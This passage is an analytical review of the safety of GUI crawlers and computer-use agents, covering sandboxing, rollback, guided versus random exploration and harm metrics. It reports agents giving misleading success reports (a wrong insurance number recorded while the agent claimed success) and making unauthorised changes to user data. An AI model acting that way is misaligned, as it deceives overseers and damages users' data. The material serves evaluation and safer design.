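Garkot and colleagues don't explain what the crawler does when GPT-4 sets GUIrilla's second flag, "system_access_required". On a Mac, typical cases would be requests for permission to use the camera, read the contacts or record the screen.

A permission dialog, like a login screen, can hide features until someone responds. But logging in gives the crawler power over an account, while pressing Allow gives the application power over the computer. If the notes application asks to read the contacts so that it can suggest people to share with, a crawler that agrees gives a real person's address book to software it has never examined.

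Refusing the permission is usually the better default on a machine with real data, since it hides only the features that depend on that permission. On a test machine with an invented address book, the crawler can grant the permission to show what the application does with the data. Either way, the crawler must first detect the dialog. The operating system often draws permission dialogs itself, so if a crawler reads only the application's own accessibility tree, its clicks may stop working without it detecting the dialog that blocks them.

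## What limits the damage when the crawler misjudges an action?

If a developer has mislabelled a trash-can button "Show info", a crawler may press it despite its execution gate and action ordering. Safeguards that limit what a click can reach or restore what it changed still help, because they don't depend on recognising the button.

### Disposable machines and invented data

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. A snapshot records its disk, and often its memory, so that the whole machine can later return to that state. Solodko and Wagle started each exploration run from a clean Windows snapshot and fully reset the machine between runs so that hidden leftovers from one run wouldn't affect the next. The reset also restores any file the crawler deleted.

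On a physical phone, the nearest equivalent is a factory reset. It can't return the phone to a chosen moment, but it leaves none of the owner's files for a crawler to delete. *Never-ending Learning of User Interfaces* (Wu, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) describes the Never-ending UI Learner, a crawler that relied on factory-reset phones. It explored about 6,000 iPhone apps to learn, among other things, which elements respond to a tap. It tapped elements and compared screenshots from before and after, so it had to press controls it did not understand. It chose elements at random or chose those its model classified with the least confidence, without regard to the impact a tap might have.

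Damage was limited because the researchers had reset the phones to factory settings and logged in to test accounts without real user data. They said this was for privacy, but it also meant that the crawler could not delete real users' data from those accounts. Each visit to an app lasted at most five minutes. The crawler performed over half a million actions in more than 5,000 device-hours, or roughly 100 an hour, so it had time for about eight per visit. A crawler is unlikely to find the account page, press Delete and confirm in eight random taps. Some taps on links and permission requests did take it outside the app, but there was little else on the freshly reset phones to damage.

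The table shows how far five safeguards contain the four kinds of harm from the notes application.

| Safeguard | Lost data | Effects on other people | Changed accounts or permissions | Crawl cut short by a logout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with snapshots | Restores local files | No protection | Restores local settings only | Restores the session if the server still accepts it |
| Factory-reset device | No personal files on the device to lose | No protection | Clears local settings only | No protection |
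| Account without real user data | Only invented data at risk | Protects only if all its contacts are test accounts | Only the test account changes | No protection, but logging in again is easy |
| Synthetic input | No protection | Keeps private details out of what the crawler types | No protection | No protection |
| Restricted network access | Protects data on servers only | Blocks messages while the restriction lasts | Protects online accounts only | No protection, and may prevent a new login |

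A test account also makes the Upgrade button harmless, provided that no payment card is on file.

Synthetic input, meaning invented text, is the weakest of the five because it can still overwrite a real note. Invented details can also match a real person's. One example in Garkot and colleagues' input prompt fills in a contacts app with the name John Smith and a number in the format of a British mobile. If the crawler then pressed Call, it might ring a stranger.

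Cutting off the network stops a message from leaving the machine, but the application may keep it in an outbox and send it when the connection returns. Whoever runs the crawl therefore has to restore the snapshot before reconnecting. Without a network, the crawler also can't log in or see most of what an online application does. Allowing only the addresses the application needs is a compromise, but it may not help much in the notes application, because the server that loads the notes probably also shares them.

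### Crawling on real Macs

Garkot and colleagues strongly recommend running crawlers in dedicated environments with anonymised profiles. They also recommend using synthetic inputs and filtering sensitive content out of the collected data. This advice is harder to follow on a Mac than on Windows or Android. They write that macOS lacks robust support for virtual machines, which makes it difficult to collect data safely and at scale.

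GUIrilla ran on four Mac minis and two MacBook Pros. Each machine supported several exploration environments in parallel, but the paper doesn't explain what separated them or whether anyone reset the machines between applications. Uninstalling each application afterwards doesn't restore a document the crawler deleted from a shared folder, and it may not reverse a change to the system settings.

The six Macs handled 1,108 applications, an average of about 185 each, not counting the thousands that failed to produce a state graph. If an early crawl changed a system setting, every later crawl on that machine could run with the change. This would harm nobody on a Mac without personal files, but it could distort the data.

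### Going back is not undoing

When a click leads somewhere unwanted, a crawler usually tries to return to an earlier screen. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, describe a crawler that records routes through phone apps, which agents later use as hints. It recovers in up to three steps:

1. After each action, it tries to return to the screen it came from, much as a person would by pressing Back.
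2. If it lands on an unexpected screen, it adds that transition to the state graph. It then looks for a recorded path from the app's starting screen to the screen it wants, and replays the path.
3. If the state graph has no such path, it restarts the app.

This is a good way to build a map, since even a failed return adds an edge to it. But all three steps change only which screen is open.

Suppose the crawler opens the last of the forty notes, clicks the trash can and then empties the Trash. Pressing Back returns it to the list, which now has 39 notes, and restarting the application loads the same 39. If the crawler replays a path that includes "open the last note" and "click the trash can", it deletes another note, whichever is now last.

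The crawler could have undone the deletion with a Restore button before it emptied the Trash. To reach the button, it would have had to go forward to the Trash folder instead of back to the list.

The crawler may not detect that a note is missing. The list screen has 43 elements, made up of three buttons and forty notes. If the last note in the list disappears and nothing else moves, 42 of the 43 elements still match, an overlap of about 0.98. Solodko and Wagle's threshold is 0.93, so their system would record a successful return to the same screen.

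Replay also works only if the app stays the same. Han and colleagues compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps, and only 44% still required exactly the same steps. Few apps update during a crawl, but advertisements and personalised content can change within minutes, so a replayed tap may hit a different control. The researchers used controlled devices and test accounts, and warn that incorrect actions can change an app's state in unintended ways.

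Going back one screen is often not enough, because a mistake may only become obvious several steps later. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can backtrack over several steps. Unlike a crawler, the agent has a task, but it explores depth-first in a similar way. A Planner model divides the task into smaller ones, and an Executor model clicks and types. After every action, a Tracker component checks progress and decides whether to continue, stop or backtrack.

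To backtrack, the Executor uses the recorded history to choose ordinary mouse and keyboard actions that should lead back to an earlier point. The Tracker then checks whether the agent has reached a valid state. If it has, the agent records the failed path and makes a new plan that avoids it. If not, the agent tries again.

Lu and colleagues tested the agent on OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks. It backtracked in 35.8% of them, taking an average of 2.72 steps per attempt. Overall, 65.5% of these attempts succeeded, and in the Chrome browser more than 80% did. Backtracking raised the share of completed tasks from 26.3% to 28.2%. The Planner and Tracker used GPT-4o, so an agent built on current models may well backtrack successfully more often.

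Even with better navigation, these figures would measure only whether the agent reaches a valid state again after backtracking. Lu and colleagues define a state as a unique configuration of the page, so an agent that deleted a file on the way could return to the right window without the file and still count as recovered. OSWorld runs in virtual machines, so such a mistake does not matter there.

### Trying an action and taking it back

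Some actions really are reversible, and a crawler could use them to learn something before it takes a bigger risk. Solodko and Wagle tested this idea in Notepad. They put one of two words, "alpha" or "beta", on the clipboard, where it makes no difference to what is on the screen. The program then had to type the response that matched the hidden word. They compared three conditions, with 20 runs each:

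| Action before the decision | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Open and close the File menu | 50% |
| Paste, then Undo | 100% |

Pasting revealed the word, and Undo restored the document before the program committed to a response. Opening the File menu was just as harmless but revealed nothing. The experiment showed that a reversible action can supply information needed for a later decision, and that an action with a predictable result may not.

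It doesn't establish that a crawler can tell which actions are reversible. The researchers chose Paste because they knew that Undo would reverse it.

During normal exploration, Solodko and Wagle's system doesn't look for reversible actions. It gives an action one point for reaching a new screen, one point for recording a new transition, and a bonus if the new screen is less ambiguous than the old one. The ambiguity of a screen is

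*u* = *ρD* + 0.5 × (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* = *n* / (*n* + 20)

Here *D* measures how much the results of the same action vary, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (as varied as possible), and *n* is the number of actions observed on that screen. With few observations, *u* stays close to 0.5.

Suppose every button in the Trash folder, including Empty Trash, always leads to the same result. *D* is then 0, and after 180 observations *u* has fallen to 0.05. The folder is almost unambiguous, but Empty Trash is still just as destructive. The reward has no term for damage, so the system may even get a bonus for going to the folder.

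The system also chooses one action at a time and doesn't simulate what might follow. Solodko and Wagle acknowledge that it therefore can't reason about sequences of actions with irreversible consequences, such as opening the Trash, pressing Empty Trash and confirming.

This approach is acceptable because the crawler runs in virtual machines. The researchers also allowed clicks only on elements of the application under study, but the system still logged 43 cases in which an action opened something else, such as a file picker or a login window. They recommend requiring explicit authorisation and putting a check before irreversible actions when the crawler is used outside a sandbox (an isolated environment such as these virtual machines).

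### Effects outside the machine

If the machine is reset only between runs, an early mistake can affect the rest of the run. A crawler that deletes all the notes in its first minute spends the next hour exploring an empty application. More frequent snapshots would help, and they are starting to add less time to a run. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can save an AI agent's files and running programs after every action. It records only what has changed and does much of the work while the agent waits for its language model. On nine system administration tasks, this added about 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for full snapshots.

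With overhead that low, a crawler could take a snapshot before every click and lose only one click to a mistake. The tests involved command-line work, databases and games, so the overhead may differ for large desktop applications.

A local snapshot doesn't include anything stored on another company's server. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes records in a remote database and writes a report about the changes on its own machine. Restoring the machine removes the report but leaves the changes in the database.

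Their system therefore sends the agent's database requests through an intermediary program called a proxy. Before a request changes any rows, the proxy saves the old values, and afterwards it records which rows were affected. To roll back, the system undoes the database changes, starting with the most recent, then restores the local snapshot. The proxy rejects any request it can't work out how to reverse before the request runs.

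This rule would be useful for a crawler too, but it's hard to apply to a graphical application. Guo and colleagues built the proxy for database commands, whose effects are explicit. When a crawler clicks Send, the application sends its own server a request that an outside program may not be able to read.

The crawler can't undo a sent message by making an opposite change, and restoring a snapshot doesn't recall it. On live apps, the only reliable protection is to stop before sending, so Zhang and colleagues' crawler for GraceBench leaves out the final confirmation.

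A payment is sometimes refundable, but a refund is a new transaction that depends on the seller. Restoring a snapshot can cause a second payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how an agent may resend a request after a restore in slightly different words, so the service treats it as new. The remedy is to record irreversible effects and reuse the recorded result instead of sending the request again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

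A crawler that restores snapshots needs to keep its state graph outside the virtual machine. If the graph is part of the snapshot, restoring the snapshot also erases the record that the crawler has already pressed "Pay now", and the crawler treats the button as untried.

Changes on a shared server can be reversed if the snapshot includes the server, as it can when researchers run their own copy of GitLab. On someone else's server, a proxy may be able to reverse every request, but Guo and colleagues' guarantee still assumes that nobody else's activity affects the data the agent reads or changes. Other people's edits to a shared document violate that assumption.

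The notes application may keep its notes on such a server and copy them to each of the owner's devices. If the crawler permanently deletes a note, the server deletes it from the owner's phone too. Restoring the snapshot brings the note back on the crawler's machine, but the next synchronisation may delete it again.

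## Do guided crawlers outperform random exploration?

A guided crawler chooses its actions by a rule, a record of earlier clicks or a model's judgement. Judging the impact of every action takes time, and a random crawler could press several controls while GPT-4 ranks those on one screen. A guided crawler therefore has to gain enough from its choices to make up for the delay. Most researchers who have compared the two kinds of crawler measured that gain as coverage.

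### GUIrilla in Stocks, Maps and Weather

Garkot and colleagues compared GUIrilla with a random crawler on three macOS applications. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Application | Crawler | Tasks found | Graph depth | Duplicate rate | Time (h:mm:ss) | Tasks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | GUIrilla | 162 | 14 | 0.08 | 0:20:51 | 7.8 |
| Stocks | Random | 32 | 16 | 0.14 | 0:29:35 | 1.1 |
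| Maps | GUIrilla | 107 | 6 | 0.10 | 0:21:00 | 5.1 |
| Maps | Random | 36 | 9 | 0.20 | 0:25:35 | 1.4 |
| Weather | GUIrilla | 73 | 6 | 0.00 | 0:10:56 | 6.7 |
| Weather | Random | 73 | 7 | 0.01 | 1:05:48 | 1.1 |

A task is a screen paired with one action, such as a click on a particular button. GUIrilla found about five times as many tasks as the random crawler in Stocks and three times as many in Maps, and it finished sooner. In Weather both crawlers found 73 tasks, perhaps because there was little else to find, but GUIrilla took 11 minutes and the random crawler took over an hour. GUIrilla found between 3.6 and 7.2 times as many tasks per minute.

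The paper doesn't say whether the totals include duplicates. If they do, removing them leaves about 149 tasks against 28 in Stocks and 96 against 29 in Maps, so the result hardly changes.

The random crawler built the deeper graph in all three applications. Depth presumably counts the steps from the first screen to the farthest one, so a crawler can score well on it while missing most of what it passes. In Stocks, the random crawler went 16 levels deep and collected 32 tasks. Depth can still be useful because account pages and advanced settings are often several screens down, but the table doesn't show which screens either crawler reached.

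### Handlers, agents or order?

These differences are large, but their cause is unclear. In the paper, Garkot and colleagues present the experiment as a test of their handlers, the fixed rules for problems such as pop-ups. On the project's page, they answer the question "Are agents necessary?" with the same gains in Stocks and Maps, but credit them to the handlers and the GPT-4 agents together.

If both crawlers ran without GPT-4, the table contains no evidence about impact ordering. If only GUIrilla used GPT-4, the crawlers differed in both ordering and handlers, and the table can't separate the two effects.

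The handlers could plausibly explain most of the gap on their own. A crawler that can't deal with a pop-up may keep clicking on the window behind it, and one that doesn't filter out hidden elements will click where there is nothing to press. Fixing these problems should produce more tasks regardless of the order of actions. Isolating the effect of the order would have required running the crawler with the handlers on, once in GPT-4's order and once in a random order.

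They also report only one run per application, although two random crawls of the same application can produce very different results. The three applications are a small sample from a dataset of 1,108, and they mostly display information, so a crawler has few opportunities to delete, send or buy anything.

The researchers didn't count harmful actions separately. Removing a saved place in Maps and opening a help page would each add one task to the total, so a crawler could improve its score by doing damage, as long as it did a different kind of damage each time.

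The comparison of exploration with and without GPT-4 promised in the 2025 paper covers only task wording, so it doesn't fill the gap. Garkot and colleagues describe GUIrilla as "not an autonomous agent" in the abstract of the 2026 workshop version and mention no such comparison there.

### Finding the controls and choosing between them

Guo, Gao and Shou (2025), in *AUTO-Explorer*, came closer to separating the two effects. They gave each crawler 500 actions in each of 10 environments on Windows, including PowerPoint, Adobe Premiere and several websites. They then trained the same small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on each crawler's screenshots and tested whether it could locate described elements in 4,800 human-labelled examples.

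| Crawler that collected the training data | How it found the controls | Elements the trained model located |
|---|---|---|
| None (model without this training) | – | 7% |
| Random | Text recognition only | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Full parser | 28% |
| Random | Full parser | 33% |
| Auto-Explorer | Full parser | 42% |

The full parser combines Windows accessibility data with text recognition and a search for known icons. Giving it to the random crawler raised the score by 20 points, and replacing random choice with Auto-Explorer's rule added another 9. Finding the controls therefore mattered more than choosing well between them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this difference, because the parser also labelled the training data and part of the 20 points probably comes from better labels rather than better exploration.

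If GUIrilla's handlers work like this parser, they could account for a large gap in Stocks and Maps without any help from the ordering.

The crawler that used GPT-4o to choose actions did worse than the one that chose at random. GPT-4o received a list of the elements on the screen and the names of those already explored, and had to select one likely to lead to more meaningful and diverse outcomes. Every crawler was limited to 500 actions, so the time GPT-4o took to choose did not count against it. Guo, Gao and Shou attribute weak results mainly to repetition. They found that crawlers which performed more unique actions produced better training data, and that Auto-Explorer performed 1.85 times as many unique actions as the random crawler with the same parser.

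Auto-Explorer makes most of its choices at random. It starts by clicking a random button it has not clicked before, compares the screen before and after, and picks at random from the elements that have just appeared. When nothing new appears, it ends that path and starts another. This is close to *ScaleCUA*'s rule and has the same weakness with confirmation dialogs, where the new elements are Delete and Cancel.

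Giving Auto-Explorer 3.5 times as many actions raised its score from 42% to 51%, about as much as the better rule did. This matters for random crawlers because they need very few resources to make extra clicks.

### 2,000 actions in GitLab

Random crawlers did much worse than guided ones in the benchmark from *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, at least when they had to create something before they could explore. Each crawler had 2,000 actions in a test copy of GitLab. Its score is the number of different functions it saw, as a percentage of the average number seen by three people who each explored for an hour. Links to different projects count as one function, so opening many similar pages doesn't raise the score.

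The researchers used three starting points. At the Abundant level, the crawler is logged in to an installation full of projects. At the Moderate level, it is logged in but the projects are gone. At the Sparse level, there are no projects or users, and the crawler starts logged out.

| Crawler | Abundant | Moderate | Sparse | Average after 500 actions | Average after 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
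| **With the page's code** | | | | | |
| Depth-first | 15.7% | 21.3% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| Random | 44.1% | 17.4% | 3.7% | 14.1% | 21.7% |
| Informed random | 70.9% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 33.7% |
| Breadth-first | 89.5% | 30.5% | 5.8% | 27.2% | 41.9% |
| Guided by GPT-4o | 80.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 49.5% | 77.2% |
| **With screenshots** | | | | | |
| Random | 37.6% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
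| Informed random | 67.6% | 23.3% | 5.2% | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| GUI-Bee (adapted) | 69.9% | 25.8% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 33.7% |
| Guided by GPT-4o | 59.3% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 59.0% |

The informed random crawler has the exact locations of the interactive elements and chooses among them at random. The plain random crawler works from screenshots and mostly clicks on random pixels. GUI-Bee, an earlier method, learns which actions are worth trying, and the version used here also has the element locations. The guided crawler uses GPT-4o to propose larger steps, such as creating a project, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to carry them out click by click.

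The guided crawler's lead comes almost entirely from the Moderate and Sparse levels. A random crawler is very unlikely to complete a registration form, so it never gets past the first few pages of an empty GitLab. Random clicking works far better when the account is full of projects. With screenshots, the informed random crawler beat the guided one at the Abundant level by 68% to 59%, but it had an unfair advantage because the guided crawler had to work out element positions for itself. Plain random clicking reached only 38%.

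The best score at the Abundant level, 89.5% of the human score, came from a breadth-first crawler that follows the links on each page and uses no language model. The benchmark gives credit for functions the crawler sees, so it can get credit for a Delete button without pressing it. If GitLab follows the rule that fetching a page should change nothing, the crawler could reach this score without altering any data. The method fails on an empty installation but would suit an account that already contains data.

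The researchers also counted how many different functions each crawler used. With the page's code, the guided crawler used about 600 on average in its 2,000 actions, compared with about 200 for the informed random crawler and about 115 for the plain random one. The guided crawler's result is the best for a tester, but a crawler that tries more functions is also more likely to try a dangerous one unless its design prevents this.

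The benchmark's ban on logging out probably helped the random crawlers most, because nothing else would have stopped them from logging out and wasting their remaining clicks. Most of the scores also come from a single run each.

### 30 minutes on six web applications

Liu and colleagues used a time limit instead in their 2026 study of web testing tools. They ran five tools for 30 minutes on each of six web applications, repeated every run five times and averaged the results. Every tool used the same login script and paused for a second between actions. The score is the percentage of branches (alternative paths the code can take) executed in the part of the program that runs in the browser.

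| Application | Crawljax | FragGen | WebExplor | WebRLED | GPTWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimeshift | 34.6% | 38.0% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 36.7% |
| Pagekit | 33.4% | 37.7% | 24.1% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Petclinic | 66.0% | 61.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 54.0% |
| Phoenix | 67.1% | 66.8% | 69.7% | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| Retroboard | 53.8% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 69.2% | 62.8% |
| Splittypie | 39.8% | 43.5% | 22.7% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
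| **Average** | 49.1% | 50.4% | 52.5% | 57.6% | 49.4% |

Crawljax and FragGen explore a state graph by fixed rules. WebExplor and WebRLED use reinforcement learning to learn, during the crawl, to prefer actions that produce good results, such as leading to new screens. In GPTWeb, GPT-4o chooses each action from a screenshot, and a smaller model finds the place to click.

GPTWeb was not the best tool on any of the six applications. Liu and colleagues say this is because it usually performed fewer than 300 actions in half an hour, a quarter to a third as many as the other tools, and because GPT-4o often repeated actions that had already failed. When GPT-4o had no record of its earlier actions, it could repeat a wrong click until time ran out, and average coverage fell to 33.5%. Giving it a summary of the functions it had tried in the last 20 steps raised coverage to 51.3%.

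The study doesn't show whether guided crawlers outperform random exploration, because Liu and colleagues left random tools out. They were also studying how crawlers decide whether two screens are the same, which random tools don't do. Crawljax's average coverage ranged from 39.4% to 54.2% depending on how it compared screens. That difference of almost 15 points is larger than the gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of the five tools. As in the *AUTO-Explorer* experiment, the choice of actions made less difference than another part of the crawler.

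Which crawler does best can also depend on how coverage is defined. On Petclinic, WebExplor executed 85% of the branches but reached only 48% of the known screens, while Crawljax executed 66% and reached 59%. Higher coverage also did not reliably mean more bugs. One version of Crawljax found 38 different failures with an average coverage of 45.6%, and the default version found 30 with 49.1%. Testers have long used coverage to look for bugs, and if it is unreliable for that, it is unlikely to be a better guide to damage.

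### Equal clicks and equal time

The GitLab benchmark stopped every crawler after the same number of actions, and Liu and colleagues stopped every tool after the same length of time. The choice can decide which crawler wins, because

*discoveries* = *discoveries per click* × *clicks per minute* × *minutes*

Suppose a guided crawler discovers something on 30% of its clicks but makes only 10 clicks a minute, while a random crawler discovers something on 10% of its clicks and makes 40 a minute. After 300 clicks each, the guided crawler has made 90 discoveries and the random one 30. But the guided crawler takes 30 minutes to make 300 clicks, and in that time the random one makes 1,200 clicks and 120 discoveries.

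Both crawlers find new things more slowly as fewer remain. The researchers published the GitLab scores at several stages, which makes it possible to see this effect. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPTWeb was three to four times slower than the other tools. If the guided GitLab crawler were four times slower than the informed random one, it would complete 500 actions in the time the random crawler took to complete 2,000.

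| What the crawler works with | Informed random, 2,000 actions | Guided, 2,000 actions (equal clicks) | Guided, 500 actions (equal time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page's code | 33.7% | 77.2% | 49.5% |
| Screenshots | 32.1% | 59.0% | 21.0% |

With equal clicks, the guided crawler outperforms the informed random crawler in both rows. With equal time, it still does better when it can read the page's code, but worse when it has only screenshots. This calculation is rough because the slowdown comes from a different tool in a different study, and the informed random crawler has the elements' locations. Plain random clicking on screenshots reached 16.6%, which the guided crawler would still beat at a quarter of the speed.

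The real difference in speed could be larger or smaller. Liu and colleagues' one-second pause slows fast tools more than slow ones, so a random crawler without a pause could make far more than four times as many clicks as a guided one. But the guided crawlers in these experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind today's best. A current model would probably waste fewer clicks, and a faster one would lose less time.

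The length of the run also affects the comparison. Stafeev and Pellegrino (2024), in *SoK*, compared crawling methods for websites and found that the differences became more noticeable after about 30 seconds for code coverage, 50 seconds for links and 100 seconds for JavaScript files. A very short run can therefore miss a real difference, while a very long one favours the crawler that eventually covers the most, even if it is slow.

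GUIrilla compared crawlers without equalizing their time or number of clicks. Its six crawls lasted between 11 and 66 minutes, and the paper doesn't report how many clicks each crawler made. Comparing tasks per minute corrects for the difference in time, but can't show whether the random crawler chose its clicks badly or just clicked slowly.

Limiting a crawl by time makes sense for someone who rents virtual machines by the hour. On a real account, the number of clicks matters more because each click is a risk. In the example above, the random crawler made a third more discoveries but needed four times as many clicks.

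### The case for random exploration

Random exploration has outperformed more elaborate methods before. Choudhary, Gorla and Orso (2015), in *Automated Test Input Generation for Android*, ran the main testing tools of the time on more than 60 real apps. They measured code coverage, the number of failures found, compatibility with different Android versions, and ease of use. Android's Monkey, a random tool and the simplest one tested, did best overall, though it covered less than half of the apps' code. It beat research tools that built a model of the app or analysed its code.

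According to Choudhary and colleagues, random tools generate events very efficiently, so they are well suited to stress testing. But they rarely produce a highly specific input, such as a valid password, and they repeat themselves because they keep no record of what they have covered. They also can't detect when they are finished, so someone has to set a limit. Monkey had the practical advantage of coming with Android's developer tools, so it needed no separate installation. The researchers left some rival tools out of the study because they couldn't obtain them or get them to run.

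A later study, *Seven Reasons Why* (2020), suggests that developers of testing tools concentrate too much on exploration strategy and put little effort into other improvements. The researchers analysed Monkey's runs on 68 benchmark apps by hand to find the obstacles that limited its coverage, then estimated how much coverage it would gain without them. GUIrilla's handlers remove obstacles of this kind, and a random crawler could use the same handlers.

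Stafeev and Pellegrino found that adding randomness to systematic web crawling improved it. They rebuilt 27 crawling algorithms and variants and ran them on 11 web applications and a large set of popular websites. The randomised algorithms, especially randomised breadth-first crawling, outperformed the standard ones, with average gains from 8% for lines of code to 21% for JavaScript files. Randomised breadth-first crawling is only partly random, because it still works outward from the starting page. No single configuration was best for every purpose.

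Guided crawlers can get stuck in ways that random ones don't. In the GitLab run where the guided crawler did no better than simple baselines, it failed three times to create a project, and its preference for novelty then steered it away from trying again. WebExplor had a similar problem on Pagekit, where early rewards on the landing page kept it there and left the settings largely untested. WebRLED, the best tool on average in the same study, starts with a phase of random actions and updates its preferences less often. It covered twice as much of Splittypie as WebExplor did, which the researchers attribute to this difference in learning.

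A language model can repeat the same mistake on every run. If it misclassifies an unlabeled icon as decoration, it will probably do so each time, and running the crawler again won't help. A crawler that clicks at random among 20 controls has a 99.4% chance of pressing that icon at least once in 100 clicks. This is useful if the icon opens a hidden menu, but the crawler is just as likely to press an icon that empties the trash.

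A random crawler can still be restricted, because an execution gate works the same way whether a model or a random number generator selected the action. A gate that only compares labels with a word list would take almost no time, so the crawler could remain fast. This gate would still let through an icon with no label, so the crawler would also need a disposable machine and invented data.

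## How can the safety of a crawler be measured?

A safety test for a crawler has to measure both harm and usefulness, because a crawler that never clicks does no harm but maps only one screen, while one that presses everything, including Delete and Send, may get the best coverage score. Garkot and colleagues did not count harmful actions when they compared their crawler with a random one, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a count for their GraceBench crawler.

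A low harm count can be just as misleading if the agent completes few tasks. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, many of them for dental practices, clinics and accounting. With prompts written by experts, GPT-5.4 left the data in an acceptable state every time but completed only one of the 28 tasks.

### Five measures

The table lists five measures and how a bad crawler could do well on each one.

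| Measure | Calculation | How a bad crawler can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per run | Harmful actions ÷ runs | Click nothing |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 clicks | 1,000 × harmful actions ÷ clicks | Press Help over and over |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Harmless actions blocked ÷ harmless actions proposed | Block nothing |
| Coverage at an equal budget | Screens or functions reached after the same time or number of clicks | Press everything |
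| Requests for human help | Requests ÷ runs | Never ask, even at a login screen |

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, report three similar measures side by side for phone agents. Their system estimates the risk of each action an agent proposes and holds back any action above a threshold. They tested it on 150 tasks that involve a harmful step and 150 harmless tasks from the same apps. These are some of the results on the harmful tasks:

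| System | Harm rate | Wrongful interventions | Tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no safeguard | 0.4% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| AutoGLM, no safeguard | 3.6% | 1.6% | 44.4% |
| AutoGLM with a rule-based gate | 24.4% | 46.2% | 47.5% |
| CORA | 4.4% | 19.2% | 79.8% |

GPT-5 has the lowest harm rate, and AutoGLM with no safeguard has a lower one than CORA, but CORA has by far the best result in the last column. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can easily get a harm rate near zero by doing almost nothing, which they think partly explains GPT-5's result. CORA's interventions were also much less disruptive on the harmless tasks, where only 0.42% were wrongful.

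The result for the rule-based gate is odd, because a gate that only blocks actions shouldn't cause new harm. Part of the increase may come from the denominator. If the harm rate is the share of executed actions that are harmful, blocking 46% of the harmless ones would raise AutoGLM's rate from 3.6% to about 6.5%, even if the gate stopped nothing harmful. Most of the increase is still unexplained. Feng and colleagues say that fixed rules fail to generalise across changing screens, which would explain why a gate doesn't reduce harm but not why harm increases.

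### Two crawlers that change places

In an invented example, a tester runs two crawlers on the notes application many times, for an hour each time, and averages the results. The fast crawler picks controls at random and has a simple word-list gate. The careful crawler waits for a language model to judge every screen.

| Measure | Fast crawler | Careful crawler | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per run | 2,400 | 300 | – |
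| Harmful actions per run | 1.2 | 0.6 | Careful |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 clicks | 0.5 | 2.0 | Fast |
| Screens reached in an hour | 120 | 90 | Fast |
| Screens reached after 300 clicks | 40 | 90 | Careful |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 2% | 15% | Fast |
| Requests for human help per run | 0 | 4 | Fast |

The owner of the notes should care most about harm per run, which is the damage done in an hour of crawling. By that measure the careful crawler is twice as safe, but only because it clicks so much less. Each of its clicks is four times as likely to do damage. If its developers switched to a faster model and changed nothing else, it would click more per hour and could easily become the more dangerous of the two.

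The fast crawler made no requests for help, but this is an advantage only if no screen required it. The crawler may have spent half of each hour typing meaningless text into a login form.

Averages also don't show when the harm happens. A crawler that leaves destructive controls until last may do all its damage in its final 20 clicks, so a tester who stops it early will find nothing wrong. The tester should therefore record the time of each harmful action and report the number so far at several points in the crawl.

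Finally, the harmful actions may not be equally bad. The fast crawler's 1.2 might be deleted drafts, while the careful crawler's 0.6 might be emails to a colleague. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a five-point scale for collateral damage, from 1 (severe unnecessary damage to system or user data) to 5 (nothing valuable or necessary broken). Testers could grade each harmful action on a similar scale and publish the grades with the counts.

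### Reading harm from the data

Reintjes and colleagues started every run in a fresh virtual machine. They checked for damage by saving the relevant files and database records before each run and comparing them with their state afterwards. The screen and the crawler's own report are poor evidence of damage.

In one run, an agent had to add a patient to a dental program. The agent reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A tester who relied on the agent's report would have counted the run as a success.

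Reintjes and colleagues sort runs by whether the agent reported success and whether it left an acceptable result. This distinguishes agents that would look similar on a completion score. With expert-written prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.6% of the tasks correctly and left an unacceptable result in 10.7%. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 42.9% and 35.7%. The unacceptable results include wrong answers, such as an incorrect patient number, so not all of them were damage.

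A crawler has no intended result to compare with, so the tester has to decide in advance which changes are allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, provides a simple rule for this:

*collateral damage* = *changes made* − *changes allowed*

The minus sign removes the allowed changes from the set of all changes. In the notes application, the tester might allow the crawler to create notes and edit the ones it created. Changing any of the original forty notes, sending anything or altering an account setting would count as damage. The tester still needs a severity scale, because this measures whether the crawler stayed within its limits but not how much harm it caused.

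Comparing snapshots from only the start and end of a run misses some damage. If the crawler turns on "Public links" and turns it off again ten minutes later, the two snapshots match, although strangers could have read the notes in between. A sent email may leave no trace on the crawler's machine if the crawler deletes its copy. The benchmark avoids this problem by extracting every successful change from the record of the agent's tool calls. A crawler clicks buttons instead of calling tools, so a tester would instead need a database log, a test mail server that captures outgoing messages and a dummy payment service.

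The benchmark's results show that task success is a poor guide to side effects. Across 11 models and 201 tasks, 15.2% of runs made a change the user had not authorised. Among runs that met the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

### A test with planted controls

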